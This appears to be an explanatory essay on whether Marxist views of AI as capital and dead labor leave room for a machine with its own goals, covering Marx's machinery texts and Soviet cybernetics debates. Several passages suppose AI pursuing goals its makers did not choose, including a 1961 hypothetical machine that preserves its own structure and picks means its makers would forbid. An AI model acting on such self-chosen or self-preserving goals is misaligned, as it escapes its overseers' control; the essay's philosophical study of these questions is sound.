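# Marxist accounts of AI as fixed capital and accumulated labor, and whether they leave room for a machine with its own goals

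## The dispute and the concepts it uses

Marxist theory treats a machine as the product of past human work that somebody now owns as capital, or wealth used to gain more wealth. Marx applied this idea to nineteenth-century factory machinery, and many of his followers now apply it to artificial intelligence. The political theorist Jodi Dean gave it a widely circulated form in *AI is Capital* (May 22, 2026): "when you talk to an LLM, you are talking to capital." An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Dean argues that Claude is capital, not a friend or therapist, and that capital is a headless process of accumulation. In her account, what a chatbot says makes no difference to that process, just as it makes no difference to the market whether the goods sold are bullets or dolls.

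Much research on AI safety starts instead from the idea that a language model could come to pursue goals that none of its makers or owners chose. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. A policy brief issued with the letter warned that such systems might pursue goals they had set for themselves, with almost no regard for human rights, safety or even survival. The dispute is over whether that warning must be mistaken if Dean's sentence is true.

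### Three claims

Writers who answer yes usually rely on three claims, and often run them together:

1. The ownership claim: AI is a product of social labor, the combined work of a great many people, and companies own it as capital.
2. The instrument view: an AI therefore only carries out the purposes of capital or of its owners, and has no goals of its own.
3. The fetishism charge: talk of rogue AI, an AI that acts on goals its makers did not intend and beyond their control, therefore mistakes a social power for a power of the machine.

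Dean explicitly makes the ownership claim, arguing that billions of people produced the training data in their everyday dealings over recorded history and that a few companies treat the result as a private resource. The post's remarks about Claude's indifference lean toward the instrument view, but it never mentions rogue AI. Blix and Glimmer go further in *Why We Fear AI*, where they hold that machines acquire a kind of will only in their role as capital.

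A person can accept the ownership claim and reject the rest. *Capital Volume II*, which Friedrich Engels published from Marx's manuscripts in 1885, puts a working ox in the same class of capital as a machine. The ox still gets hungry and may refuse the plow, whoever owns it. A language model may be nothing like an ox, but the example shows only that calling something capital doesn't settle whether it wants anything.

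The instrument view can also hold without the fetishism charge, and vice versa. Someone might deny that any present AI has a goal of its own and still regard fear of a future AI that has one as an ordinary engineering worry, right or wrong, rather than fetishism. Or public talk about AI might be full of fetishism even though some particular system pursued an outcome its owners never wanted.

### Value, capital and labor

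Marx begins *Capital Volume One* (1867) with the commodity, a useful thing that people produce for exchange. Its use value is its usefulness, which depends on its physical properties. Its value is what lets it trade against other commodities in definite proportions. Marx argues that no physical property shared by corn and iron could explain the ratio at which they trade, and that the only other thing they have in common is that both are products of labor. The size of a commodity's value is therefore its socially necessary labor time, which is the time needed to produce it under normal conditions with average skill and effort. When power looms came to England, they probably halved the labor needed to weave a given quantity of yarn. Hand weavers took as long as before, but an hour of their work now counted as half an hour of social labor, so their cloth lost half its value. Most economists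 outside the Marxist tradition reject this theory, but the dispute takes its vocabulary from it.

Marx then divides capital according to what happens to its value during production. Constant capital is the part spent on buildings, machines and materials. It passes its value on to the product but adds no new value. Variable capital is the part spent on wages. It buys people's capacity to work, which can create more value than it costs. In Marx's example, a worker adds three shillings of new value in six hours, just enough to replace the wage. If the working day lasts twelve hours, the worker adds another three shillings in the other six, which the capitalist keeps as surplus value. Marxists write the value of a product as *c* + *v* + *s*, where *c* is the constant capital used up, *v* is variable capital and *s* is surplus value.

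A machine is part of constant capital (*c*). Suppose it costs £1,000 and wears out in 1,000 days. The whole machine works every day, but only a thousandth of its value, £1, enters each day's product. A machine can never pass on more value than went into it, however useful it is.

Fixed capital is the part of constant capital that lasts through many rounds of production and passes its value to the product bit by bit. Coal does not count, since the furnace consumes it at once. Whether something is fixed capital depends on its function. According to *Capital Volume II*, a machine is merchandise while its manufacturer holds it and becomes fixed capital only when a buyer puts it to work. Cattle are fixed capital when they pull a plow but raw material when a farmer fattens them for beef. Marx criticizes economists there for mistaking this economic role for a property of the thing itself. By the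 same reasoning, the chips in a data center, and arguably the trained model that runs on them, are fixed capital while a company uses them to sell a service.

Marx also distinguishes living labor from objectified labor. Living labor is the work people are doing now, and in Marx's theory it is the only source of new value. Objectified labor is past work that now exists as a product. It is also called dead labor, which fits Marx's description of the spinner's or weaver's work as something that "raises, by mere contact, the means of production from the dead." Calling an AI objectified labor therefore describes its origin and its place in the accounting of value. What the system does when somebody switches it on falls under use value, which that accounting does little to describe.

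### Commodity fetishism

A fetish, in the sense Marx borrowed from writers on religion, is an object that people have made and then credit with powers of its own. In *Capital*, Marx finds something similar in ordinary trade. Producers in a market society work separately, on their own account, and deal with one another only when they exchange products. When they treat a certain amount of linen as worth one coat, they equate the weaving with the tailoring, whether or not they realize it. Each person's work therefore counts as part of society's work only through the value of a product, and a relation between people takes the form of a relation between things.

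As exchange ratios become customary, they come to look like facts of nature. It seems as natural that a ton of iron and two ounces of gold have the same value as that a pound of each has the same weight. The ratios also keep changing, regardless of what any producer wants or expects. People find themselves controlled by the movements of objects, although these movements are only people's own actions taken together.

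Marx contrasts this with eyesight. We also see light as a property of the object and not as a stimulation of our own optic nerve, but something physical does travel from the object to the eye. Value has no connection with the physical properties of the thing that bears it, so he turns to religion for a comparison. Anyone who extends the argument to AI must therefore show that a model's apparent goals resemble value in this respect, so that no examination of the model's workings could find them.

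Explaining the illusion does not end it. Marx compares this to the discovery that air is a mixture of gases, which left the atmosphere unchanged. Someone who understands where value comes from must still pay the price on the label. Medieval serfs did not have this illusion, because they knew that the days they worked for the lord were days of their own labor. For Marx, the illusion ends only when people associate freely and run production by a common plan.

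The political theorist Norman Geras (1971), in *Essence and Appearance*, stressed how much of this Marx took to be real. Marx writes that the relations between producers appear to them "as what they really are", social relations between things. They do take that form in a market society, and the error is to believe that the form is natural. Geras observes that if people had merely forgotten that they made their own world, a reminder would cure them. He also describes the opposite mistake of calling value a convention or a fiction, which overlooks its power over people. On this reading, the fetishism charge must mean that the power people fear in AI is real but that they are wrong about where it lies.

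### How developers make a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers usually train it in three stages.

Training begins by teaching the model to predict text. The training program shows the model passages from an enormous collection of human writing and checks what probability *p* it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. After each batch of text, the program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any kind of text but has no settled way of answering questions.

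Developers then tune the model to imitate good answers written by paid workers. Other workers compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Training then adjusts the language model until its answers score well on those predictions. Some developers now use AI models to supply part of the ratings.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers or software that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at each task, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the successful ones.

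Every stage uses people's work, first the writing, then the ratings, and finally the tasks and their scoring programs. In the last stage, however, the model produces the attempts. The developers decide how to score them but not which methods the model uses to score well, and nobody writes a goal into the parameters by hand. This fits the ownership claim, but it fits the instrument view only if the tendencies that training strengthens are always the ones the developers intended.

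### Agents, goals and consciousness

A system is an agent in the minimal sense if we can best predict its behavior by assuming that it pursues some outcome and changes its means when something blocks it. The idea derives from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed treating a thing as a rational being with beliefs and desires and checking whether the resulting predictions are correct. Dennett held that anything that passes this test is a believer in the full sense, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) recounts. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the usefulness of describing a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one.

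The minimal sense requires less than either. It is close to what the philosopher David Chalmers calls a "quasi-agent", a thing with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that the prefix leaves open whether the beliefs are genuine. Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. Dean's sentence answers almost the same question, but the two answers need not conflict, since Dean's concerns the system's social relation and Chalmers's concerns how it behaves.

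Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the notion is too weak, because one could say that even ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, quasi-desires to know more about its user. Requiring that an agent change its means when blocked excludes ELIZA, whose script had no other means to try. The requirement still includes some simple devices, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that finds its way around a chair.

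A system can be an agent without having a goal of its own. A goal is the system's own if the system pursues it across different situations and neither its makers nor its owners chose it. *AI Wellbeing* discusses a simulated character, run on a language model, whose starting description included the aim of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character qualifies as an agent because its behavior would be very hard to explain without mentioning the party. But its designers chose that goal by writing it into the description, so the example is consistent with the instrument view. Makers can also cause a goal without choosing it, since training causes every tendency a model has, including any that would dismay the people who ran the training.

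A misaligned system pursues outcomes that conflict with what its makers, owners or users intended. It can do this without having a goal of its own. If a company tunes a video service to keep people watching long after they meant to stop, the system works against its users but does exactly what its owner wants. Marxists have long described this kind of case well. A system can also have a goal of its own that is not misaligned, because the goal is harmless or even welcome. A system counts against the instrument view only if it has a goal of its own, and it is a rogue AI only if that goal is also misaligned.

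Finding out whether a model has such a goal is difficult. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that observers can assume an animal has a few drives, such as feeding and fleeing, and infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, they know neither the drives nor the beliefs, and several guesses may predict the same behavior equally well. A single odd episode therefore proves little, which is why the definition requires the goal to persist across situations.

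None of these terms implies consciousness. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly argues that everyday practice gives some, though inconclusive, reason to credit language models with beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense, but that claims about felt experience call for far more caution. Behavior is an especially poor guide to experience in language models. *From cacophony to hierarchy* argues that a language model learned its whole manner of speaking from human text, whereas an animal that shows signs of pain did not learn them by copying creatures in pain. When Dean writes that Claude "doesn't care about you", the words could mean that it feels nothing for the user or that nothing in its behavior aims at the user's good or harm, and evidence for one claim would not be evidence for the other.

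## What Marx wrote about machines, 1857–1867

Marx's two best-known discussions of machinery are in his private notebooks of 1857–58 and a long chapter of *Capital* (1867). In both, he treats the machine as past labor owned by someone other than the worker who tends it, and he also gives it a soul or a will, or writes that it rules the worker. People who hold the instrument view and people who think a machine might escape its owners' control can both quote him, so it matters what he meant by these descriptions.

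### The "Fragment on Machines"

Marx filled the notebooks during an international financial crisis, chiefly to clarify his own ideas. They were first published in Moscow in 1939 as the *Grundrisse* (German for "outlines"), and a complete English translation followed in 1973. The twenty or so pages on machinery date from February 1858 and got their title from an Italian translation of 1964. Just before them, Marx copied out a definition of the factory by Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who wrote in praise of the factory system. Ure described a vast automaton with mechanical and intellectual organs, all subordinate to a self-moving force, and Marx took some of the most vivid language in his own pages from him.

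In *The Fragment on Machines*, Marx begins with the hand tool, which carries the worker's activity to the material and depends on the worker's skill to do so well. When capitalists first take over a trade, they keep its tools. Later they replace them with machines, and finally with an automatic system of machinery driven by a single moving power. The worker then carries the machine's action to the material, watches over the machine and guards against interruptions. Marx calls the workers the "conscious linkages" of the system. The machine now has the skill and strength they used to have. Marx compares it to a virtuoso performer with "a soul of its own in the mechanical laws acting through it" and describes coal and oil as its food.

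Designers use science to make a machine's lifeless parts act purposefully. The worker does not have this knowledge and experiences it only as the machine's power over him. Marx extends this to a whole society, arguing that its accumulated skill and knowledge, the product of what he calls the "social brain", come to look like an attribute of capital because they are built into machines that capitalists own.

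He then qualifies this by distinguishing machinery from capital. A machine remains useful when it stops being capital, just as gold would if it stopped being money. It makes workers dependent only because they come to it as wage workers. Nor does it follow, for Marx, that capitalism is the best social arrangement for using machines.

Marx next argues that as industry develops, output depends less on how many hours people work and more on the state of science and how they apply it. The worker "steps to the side" of production and becomes its watchman and regulator. Suppose a factory once needed 1,000 hours of work to make 1,000 coats and now needs ten hours. People have as many coats as before, but the labor that Marx's theory counts as new value has fallen by 99 percent. Capital therefore pushes labor time toward a minimum while keeping it as the only measure of wealth, and Marx expected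 this contradiction to blow capital's foundation "sky-high". Workers would take over their own surplus labor, and society would measure its wealth in free time. He quotes an 1821 pamphlet that calls a nation truly wealthy when its working day is six hours rather than twelve.

In the passage that made the Fragment famous, Marx writes that nature builds no locomotives or telegraphs. They are "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand". He says the growth of fixed capital indicates how far general social knowledge has become a direct force of production, and how far the "general intellect" has come to control the conditions of social life. He also calls machines organs of the human will over nature. This is about as close as he comes in the Fragment to the instrument view, since an organ of somebody's will presumably has no will of its own. The machines he used as examples, which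 were railways, telegraphs and spinning machines, plainly had none.

### Where the "general intellect" came from

Marx wrote the phrase "general intellect" in English in a German manuscript, and used it only once there. The Italian philosopher Paolo Virno thought it echoed Aristotle and Rousseau. Pasquinelli (2019), in *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, instead traces it to Britain in the 1820s, when reformers campaigned for popular education under the slogan "March of Intellect". In 1828 *The London Magazine* wrote that the general intellect of the country had greatly progressed. That year the cartoonist William Heath mocked the campaign by drawing a giant automaton, with a steam engine for a belly and books for a head, sweeping away clerks and clergymen with a broom.

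Pasquinelli's main candidate for the source of the phrase "general intellect" is the socialist William Thompson, who used it and several near-equivalents in an 1824 book on the distribution of wealth. Thompson argued that knowledge could become an instrument detached from labor and opposed to it, and that factories kept workers ignorant of the springs that moved the machine. Marx knew the book, because he quotes the first of these arguments in a footnote to *Capital*. The phrase was common enough that he could have picked it up elsewhere, but a British source explains the English words much better than Aristotle does. It also suggests a modest meaning, since Thompson and the magazine used the phrase for what a population knew and could learn, not for a mind inside a machine.

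Pasquinelli also traces two ideas to Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines and published a study of factories in 1832. One is that a new machine copies an existing division of labor. A workshop splits a craft into simple steps, each with its own tool, and an inventor then connects the tools and drives them all with one engine. Marx used this idea in 1847 and repeated it in the Fragment. There he says that science can produce inventions directly once industry is advanced, but that most machinery came from dividing up workers' operations until a mechanism could take them over.

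Babbage's other idea is that an employer who divides the work can save on wages by buying exactly the skill each step needs. If the hardest step takes two hours of a ten-hour job, the employer pays the skilled rate for two hours instead of ten, and a lower rate for the other eight.

On Pasquinelli's reading, Marx replaces the general intellect in *Capital* with the "collective worker", the combined body of specialized workers whose cooperation the machine imitates. He also drops the forecast that accumulating knowledge will bring capitalism down, since better machines now help employers extract more surplus labor. On this reading, the intelligence in a machine is the intelligence of the cooperation it replaced. This fits the early spinning mill, but Marx thought it had limits. In the machinery chapter, he writes that designers of a developed system analyze the process in itself, without asking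 how human hands would carry it out.

Spence (2019), in *Marx against Marx*, argues that the Fragment is about fixed capital and that enthusiasts have mistaken its subject. Several of them, including the Italian workerists' successors, treat the general intellect as a new force that points beyond industrial capitalism. Spence argues that every society has a general intellect of some kind, and that the new element in Marx's account is machinery that can absorb it and put it to work. Marx used "productive force" loosely in these notebooks, for labor, science, industry and intensity of output, so "direct force of production" is a less weighty term than it sounds to later Marxists.

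Spence also finds the Fragment narrow. Marx treats value there as if production alone created it, whether or not anybody buys the product. He discusses no particular factory or country. The workers have no unions or politics, and the final crisis follows from the logic of fixed capital without any action on their part. In newspaper articles and letters from the same months, Marx explained the real crisis as one of trade, money and debt. Spence concludes that the Fragment was a failed private thought experiment in which Marx isolated fixed capital and pushed it to its limit.

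The textual half of Spence's argument is hard to dispute, since fixed capital runs through the whole Fragment and the general intellect appears in one sentence. Spence goes too far in adding that Marx later rejected the concept of fixed capital. The footnote cited as evidence only ranks it below the division into constant and variable capital, and the manuscripts behind *Capital Volume II* still use it a good deal. But Marx had no theory of intelligent machines, and anyone who cites the general intellect as one relies on two words from a notebook.

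### The machinery chapter of *Capital*

In 1867, Marx described developed machinery as having three parts. The motor supplies movement, the transmission (shafts, belts and gears) regulates and distributes it, and the working machine acts on the material. He argued that the industrial revolution began with the working machine, not the steam engine. A person at a spinning wheel normally spun one thread, and very few people could spin two at once. Germans tried to have one spinner work two wheels with both hands and both feet, but this proved too difficult. The spinning jenny worked twelve to eighteen spindles from the start. Once a mechanism held the tools, a man, an ass or a waterwheel could turn it, and the growing size of these machines created the need for a better engine.

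Marx's remarks on motors bear on the instrument view. He writes that the horse was the worst of the older motors, partly because it was expensive and partly because "a horse has a head of his own". Wind was too variable. The power of Watt's steam engine, by contrast, was entirely under human control, and when manufacturers began to build machines with machines, they needed a motor that could exert any amount of force and still be perfectly controlled. Yet the mill owner owned the horse as fully as the engine. Marx evidently regarded obedience as a technical property that only some means of production had.

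Marx calls a system of machines an automaton when the machines carry out all the movements and need workers only to tend them. Some of these machines respond to events by stopping themselves: a drawing frame, which draws out fiber for spinning, stops when a strand breaks, and a power loom stops when its shuttle runs out of thread. Neither is an agent even in the minimal sense, because each has only one response and cannot try other means.

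Marx then returns to Ure, who had described the factory in two ways without noticing the difference. Ure described it first as workers of all ages tending a system of machines, and then as an automaton with the workers merely some of its organs. According to Marx, the first description fits every possible large-scale use of machinery, while the second fits only its use by capital. Who is in charge in a factory therefore depends on the social arrangement, and could change even if the machines stayed the same.

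In this chapter, Marx writes that the automaton, "as capital, and because it is capital", has intelligence and will "in the person of the capitalist", and that it longs to overcome the resistance of the people who work at it. The capitalist has financial reasons to keep it running. A machine that runs sixteen hours a day for seven and a half years passes on the same total value as one that runs eight hours a day for fifteen years, but its owner recovers the money in half the time. The owner has reason to hurry because a cheaper or better model may reduce the machine's value, however new it is. An idle machine also deteriorates. To workers on the night shift, the owner's reasons for running the machine may well look like the machine's own wish to keep running.

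Employers also used machines as weapons against workers. Marx thought one could write a whole history of the inventions made since 1830 solely to arm capital against workers' revolts. He put the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine, first among them. Ure had welcomed it because he expected it to restore order among the industrious classes. James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, told an official commission on trade unions that after the long engineers' strikes of 1851 he had brought in self-acting tools, cut the number of grown men he employed from 1,500 to 750, and considerably increased his profits.

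Even so, Marx blames capital's use of machines, not the machines themselves. The Luddites destroyed machinery in the English manufacturing districts in the 1810s, and he comments that workers needed time and experience to learn this distinction. He argues that machinery in itself shortens working hours and lightens labor, but does the opposite when capital uses it. The economists he was attacking agreed that machinery itself was not to blame, and concluded that there was nothing to complain of. Marx compares them to Bill Sikes, the murderer in Dickens's *Oliver Twist*. He has Sikes tell the jury that the knife is to blame for the cut throat, and that abolishing knives would return everyone to barbarism.

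Marx's joke about the knife depends on the knife going where the hand takes it. A loom is like the knife as long as it does what its owner wants. If a machine did something its owner did not want, people could still ask what the owner was using it for, but they would also have to ask why it behaved as it did. Even the self-acting mule is harder to separate from its use than Marx suggests, because it was designed to let employers do without skilled spinners, and a workers' cooperative that took over the mill would still have had a machine designed for that purpose.

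### What a machine's value leaves out

Take a machine that took 1,000 hours to build and makes 100,000 pieces before it wears out. In Marx's theory it passes on to each piece

1,000 hours ÷ 100,000 pieces = 0.01 hour,

or 36 seconds of labor. If the material in each piece took 0.05 hour to produce and a worker spends 0.04 hour on it, the finished piece has a value of 0.10 hour. Only the worker's 0.04 hour is new.

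Suppose an engineer doubles the machine's lifetime output without adding any labor. Each of the 200,000 pieces then receives 0.005 hour. Each piece would also receive 0.005 hour if output stayed at 100,000 but, before the machine started work, somebody found a way to build the same model in 500 hours. The machine itself would be unchanged, but Marx values it by the labor needed to reproduce it now. The original figure of 0.01 hour would also be the same for a machine that stamped buttons and one that played chess, provided that each took 1,000 hours to build and did its job 100,000 times.

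Marx writes that a machine's value depends on the process that produced it, not on the one it enters. He measures its productiveness separately, by the human labor it replaces. He calculates that 150 hours of work with self-acting mules turned 366 pounds of cotton into yarn, which would have taken 27,000 hours at the spinning wheel. This measure comes closer to what the machine can do, but it is still a number of hours, and one would have to observe a mule to learn how it behaves when a thread breaks.

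In a commentary on *Chapter 8* of *Capital*, Harry Cleaver finds even the verbs in this theory misleading. Marx writes that labor preserves and transfers value, and he once describes value's "metempsychosis", a soul's passage from one body to another. These words make value sound like a substance, but Cleaver considers it a social and political aspect of labor. The phrase "dead labor" can mislead in the same way, because no part of the mechanism contains the 1,000 hours.

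### The architect and the bee

Marx introduces purpose into his theory through human labor. He writes that a spider works much like a weaver and a bee puts many architects to shame, but even the worst architect differs from the best bee in that he "raises his structure in imagination before he erects it in reality". The worker likewise imagines the result before starting, and must keep his will in line with that purpose throughout the work. Machines in this chapter are instruments with no such role, useless until living labor rouses them from their "death-sleep".

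Marx uses the comparison with the spider and the bee to define his subject. He sets aside instinctive forms of labor and considers only labor in its exclusively human form. His criterion is the ability to imagine a result and then work toward it, and he never asks whether anything artificial could meet it. The passage therefore does not prove that no machine could have a purpose.

Marx's criterion is also stricter than the minimal sense of agency. A bee that looks for another way into the hive when its usual one is blocked is pursuing an outcome and changing its means, though by Marx's standard it is not an architect. A machine could also fail to meet that standard and still pursue something its owner never chose.

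The factory worker also fits the comparison rather badly. In a passage of *Capital* that Pasquinelli quotes, Marx writes that an independent craftsman exercises knowledge, judgment and will, but that modern production requires these faculties only for the workshop as a whole. A worker who minds one machine in a long chain may not be able to picture the finished cloth, and doesn't need to. The owner now holds the plan, and the worker contributes only close attention.

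### Which passages are theory

The passages in which Marx describes machines and other means of production as alive can be sorted by whether he also gives a plain statement that could replace the image. When he gives the machine a soul, he says in the same sentence that the soul consists of mechanical laws. He calls the factory system a "mechanical monster" with a "demon power" just after describing the engine, the transmission and the machines he means. When he writes that labor makes the means of production alive, he inserts "as it were". A reader could remove all three images without losing any of the theory.

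The automaton's will is partly a figure of speech for the owner's reasons for imposing long hours. Marx thinks that the situation pushes capitalists toward long hours without their being conscious of it. Elsewhere in *Capital* he calls capital itself an "automatic subject", which places the will even further from any particular person, though still not in the machine.

Much of Marx's theory that the machine rules the worker is literally true. Marx writes that the instruments of labor employ the worker under capitalism in general, but that this inversion acquires "technical and palpable reality" only in the factory. There, the worker has to follow the machine's movements at the machine's speed. Because the motion comes from the machinery, the owner can replace one set of workers with another without stopping it, as mill owners did when they used relays of workers between 1848 and 1850.

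Marx's theory of fetishism therefore does not apply unchanged to machines. Unlike the value of a coat, which no examination of the coat will reveal, the speed of a loom can be measured with a watch. A weaver who complains that the loom drives him is describing something real, and is mistaken only if he thinks it would drive him the same way under any owner.

### Machines that learn

In these texts Marx never describes a machine with an aim that its owner lacks. He had no reason to, because the machines he knew repeated movements that their builders had worked out in advance. In the Fragment he attributes their purposeful action to their construction, so whoever understood the construction also knew the purpose. Someone can understand how a language model was built without knowing what purpose it acts on, because its developers do not choose the methods it learns.

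Marx's sentence about the capitalist's will applies to the automaton "as capital, and because it is capital", meaning in its function of making a profit. A defender of the instrument view could answer that the sentence covers every machine, however it is made, but this restriction counts against that reading. Marx had insisted in 1858 that a machine's existence as machinery is not identical with its existence as capital, and he considered what it does as machinery a matter for engineers.

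Marx came closest to the question of machines with their own goals when he quoted Aristotle, who imagined tools that did their work on command or even of their own accord, so that masters would need no slaves. Marx commented that the machines had arrived and had lengthened the working day. Both assumed that a tool acting of its own accord would do the work it was meant to do. Marx ranked the horse below the steam engine as a source of power partly because a horse did not always do that work.

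## Soviet philosophers on whether machines can think, 1950–1987

Marx never asked whether a machine could form a purpose, but the arrival of computers forced Soviet philosophers to ask, because their country's official philosophy, dialectical materialism, claimed to explain both matter and mind. It taught that mind is a product of highly organized matter. It also taught that nature develops in leaps, in which enough gradual change produces a new quality, so that living things obey laws that physics and chemistry alone do not explain. People on both sides of the debate over thinking machines appealed to both doctrines.

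### From pseudoscience to official science

The argument began with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener launched with a 1948 book. During the anti-American campaigns of Stalin's last years, Soviet philosophy journals and popular magazines condemned it as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Kirtchik (2023) notes in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* that these attacks did not hold back the computers themselves, because the state and the army wanted them.

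Anatoly Kitov, a military engineer, read Wiener's banned book in 1951 in the closed library of a bureau that was building one of the first Soviet computers. From 1953 he and the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov lectured on cybernetics at leading research institutes, although the 1954 *Dictionary of Philosophy* still called it a reactionary pseudoscience. In 1955 the journal *Voprosy filosofii* (Questions of Philosophy) printed the first favorable Soviet article on cybernetics. Kitov had written it long before, Lyapunov helped finish it, and Sergei Sobolev, a member of the Academy of Sciences, added his name to give it authority. Flores's *Soviet Cybernetics* (2022) includes an English translation of the article and a short biography of Kitov.

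The article explains control as the use of a little energy to direct a great deal of it, as when a telephone call stops a factory. Signals about what the controlled object is doing return to the controller, which corrects its commands accordingly. The same scheme of feedback describes an automatic regulator and the nerves that guide a hand. Kitov and his co-authors also gave Soviet philosophers a measure of information. A choice among *n* equally likely messages carries log₂ *n* bits, so picking one message out of eight carries three. If the messages have different probabilities *p*, the average is

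*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

This is the average of −log *p*, the quantity that developers now use as a penalty when they train a language model.

The article cautiously credited computers with some functions of human thought "in its simplest forms" and stressed that a mathematician must write the program in advance. But it also noted that a computer can choose its next step based on the results so far, and can alter its own commands because it stores them as numbers alongside its data. It can therefore work out much of its own program from a few general principles that a person gave it at the start.

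### Thought without life

In 1959 M. N. Andryushchenko argued in the journal *Filosofskie nauki* (Philosophical Sciences) that a machine cannot think because, however elaborate, it remains inorganic, and thought belongs to a higher form of matter. Andryushchenko added that "a machine has no aim, no needs, and no criteria." Three readers disagreed, and the journal printed their letter in 1960 with Andryushchenko's reply. An American government service translated the exchange in 1961.

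In *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics* (1961), Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in answered two objections to the belief in thinking machines. To critics who called it idealism, the doctrine that mind comes before matter, they replied that a machine is a material object. To critics who called it mechanistic, because it seemed to reduce thought to physics, they replied with a comparison to life, which arose from inorganic matter as its organization became more complex. A scientist who created a living thing artificially would not have shown that life is only physics and chemistry. In the same way, a sufficiently complex machine might acquire something like thought, and thought would still be a new quality. Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in acknowledged that only living things have become conscious on Earth, but considered it geocentric to conclude that nothing else could. They added that in the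 age of space flight people should be prepared to meet minds with another basis.

To answer the point about aims, they imagined a machine rather like some current AI systems. Its makers would give it one general algorithm. It would take in reports from artificial sense organs, together with humanity's accumulated knowledge, written in a formal language. From these it would construct several possible programs for its own conduct and choose the best by criteria in the general algorithm, one of which could be preserving its own structure. Choosing a program would amount to setting a goal, and running the program would amount to pursuing it.

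A machine that must preserve its own structure would probably be an agent in the minimal sense. It is harder to decide whether its goals would be its own, because it would choose only how to meet a criterion that its makers chose. Still, it could choose means that they would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

Andryushchenko conceded that a machine with a property *analogous* to consciousness would not contradict dialectical materialism. She also accepted that self-organizing machines could find solutions their designers had not foreseen, and she mentioned the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network, as a step in that direction. But she denied that this was thinking, because the machine had no needs. An animal learns to avoid an obstacle because hitting it hurts, and its reflexes help it survive. A cybernetic toy can also learn to avoid the obstacle, but its builder could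 just as well have made it bump into the obstacle forever.

Living things must exchange matter with their surroundings or fall apart. Andryushchenko thought that all needs, and eventually thinking, grow out of this exchange. A machine, by contrast, keeps best when nobody uses it. She discussed imaginary automata that sought the sun to charge their batteries and moved into the shade when the batteries were full. Shut in the dark, they would keep their structure indefinitely and start again once recharged. She also discussed Marx's bee, whose cells have the shape that mathematicians later proved most economical. Nobody concludes from this that the bee thinks, so a machine's correct answers do not show that it thinks either.

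The toy is a fair example of a goal that belongs entirely to the builder. The argument from metabolism shows only that a machine need not act to continue existing, but people pursue many things that do nothing to keep them alive, and sometimes die for them. The contrast with the toy also does not apply to every machine, because it assumes the builder decided how the machine will react. Language model developers reward results and leave most of the model's reactions to training.

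### Kolmogorov's lecture and Dneprov's stadium

The leading mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov sided with those he called radical cyberneticians. In his 1961 public lecture *Automata and Life*, he argued that science could in principle study and model the human mind. He defined life and intelligence by what a system does, so an artificial mind would not need to copy the structure or material of a natural one. He answered the complaint that computers only do arithmetic by saying that very many elements, each purely arithmetical, "can acquire qualitatively new properties" together. This reply drew on the official doctrine that quantitative change produces qualitative leaps, which his philosophical opponents had used to argue that machines could not think.

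Kolmogorov did not believe that the computers of 1961 could think. He dismissed the machine music and poetry of the day as products of an extremely simplified idea of human creativity, and called himself a great skeptic in practice. He objected only to philosophers who used the claim that a machine contains no dialectic as an excuse not to investigate.

According to Kirtchik, Soviet writers repeated two arguments against him in many books and articles. One was that calculation is mechanical and creation is not, so computers can only reproduce existing patterns, not form new ideas. The other was that human thinking is social and comes from the joint activity of many generations, not from the chemistry of a brain, so imitating the brain would not reproduce it.

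Anatoly Dneprov, an engineer who wrote science fiction, added a third consideration in *The Game* (1961). In the story, 1,400 delegates to a congress of young mathematicians take up fixed positions in a stadium and spend several hours passing zeros and ones to one another, following rules the organizer has given them. Afterward he tells them that they have translated a short phrase from Portuguese into Russian, which none of them had realized. He argues that if thinking people could do this without understanding it, it makes no sense to attribute thought to a machine made of unthinking parts: "even the most subtle imitation of thinking by machines is not thinking itself."

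The American philosopher John Searle published a very similar argument in 1980, known as the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols with one another. To people outside, the answers seem to come from a Chinese speaker, yet the person inside understands none of them. Searle's version is tighter in one respect, because a single person carries out every step and still does not understand. Dneprov spreads the work over 1,400 people, so a reader can easily suppose that the stadium as a whole did something that no delegate did.

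Kolmogorov's remark about arithmetical elements answers Dneprov directly, since no single nerve cell understands Portuguese either. The story is also hard to reconcile with the other Soviet objection to thinking machines. If thought belongs to collective activity and not to individual heads, the ignorance of each delegate should not matter. A defender of the social theory would need a different objection to the stadium, perhaps that the delegates were not acting together on anything they cared about.

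### Ilyenkov on where thinking takes place

Evald Ilyenkov (1924–1979), a Marxist philosopher at the Academy's Institute of Philosophy whose employers often regarded him as a heretic, gave the social argument its fullest form. He held that thinking does not take place inside the skull. Filosofia's *Ilyenkov, Evald* gives the example of a potter. The jar's form comes from the activity of shaping the clay with hands and tools, not from the clay or the potter's body, and that activity follows patterns that other people established and passed on. Ilyenkov called such patterns "the ideal". A child meets them in spoons, towels and chairs, and acquires a mind by learning to use these things as other people do. In the process, the brain becomes an organ of thought.

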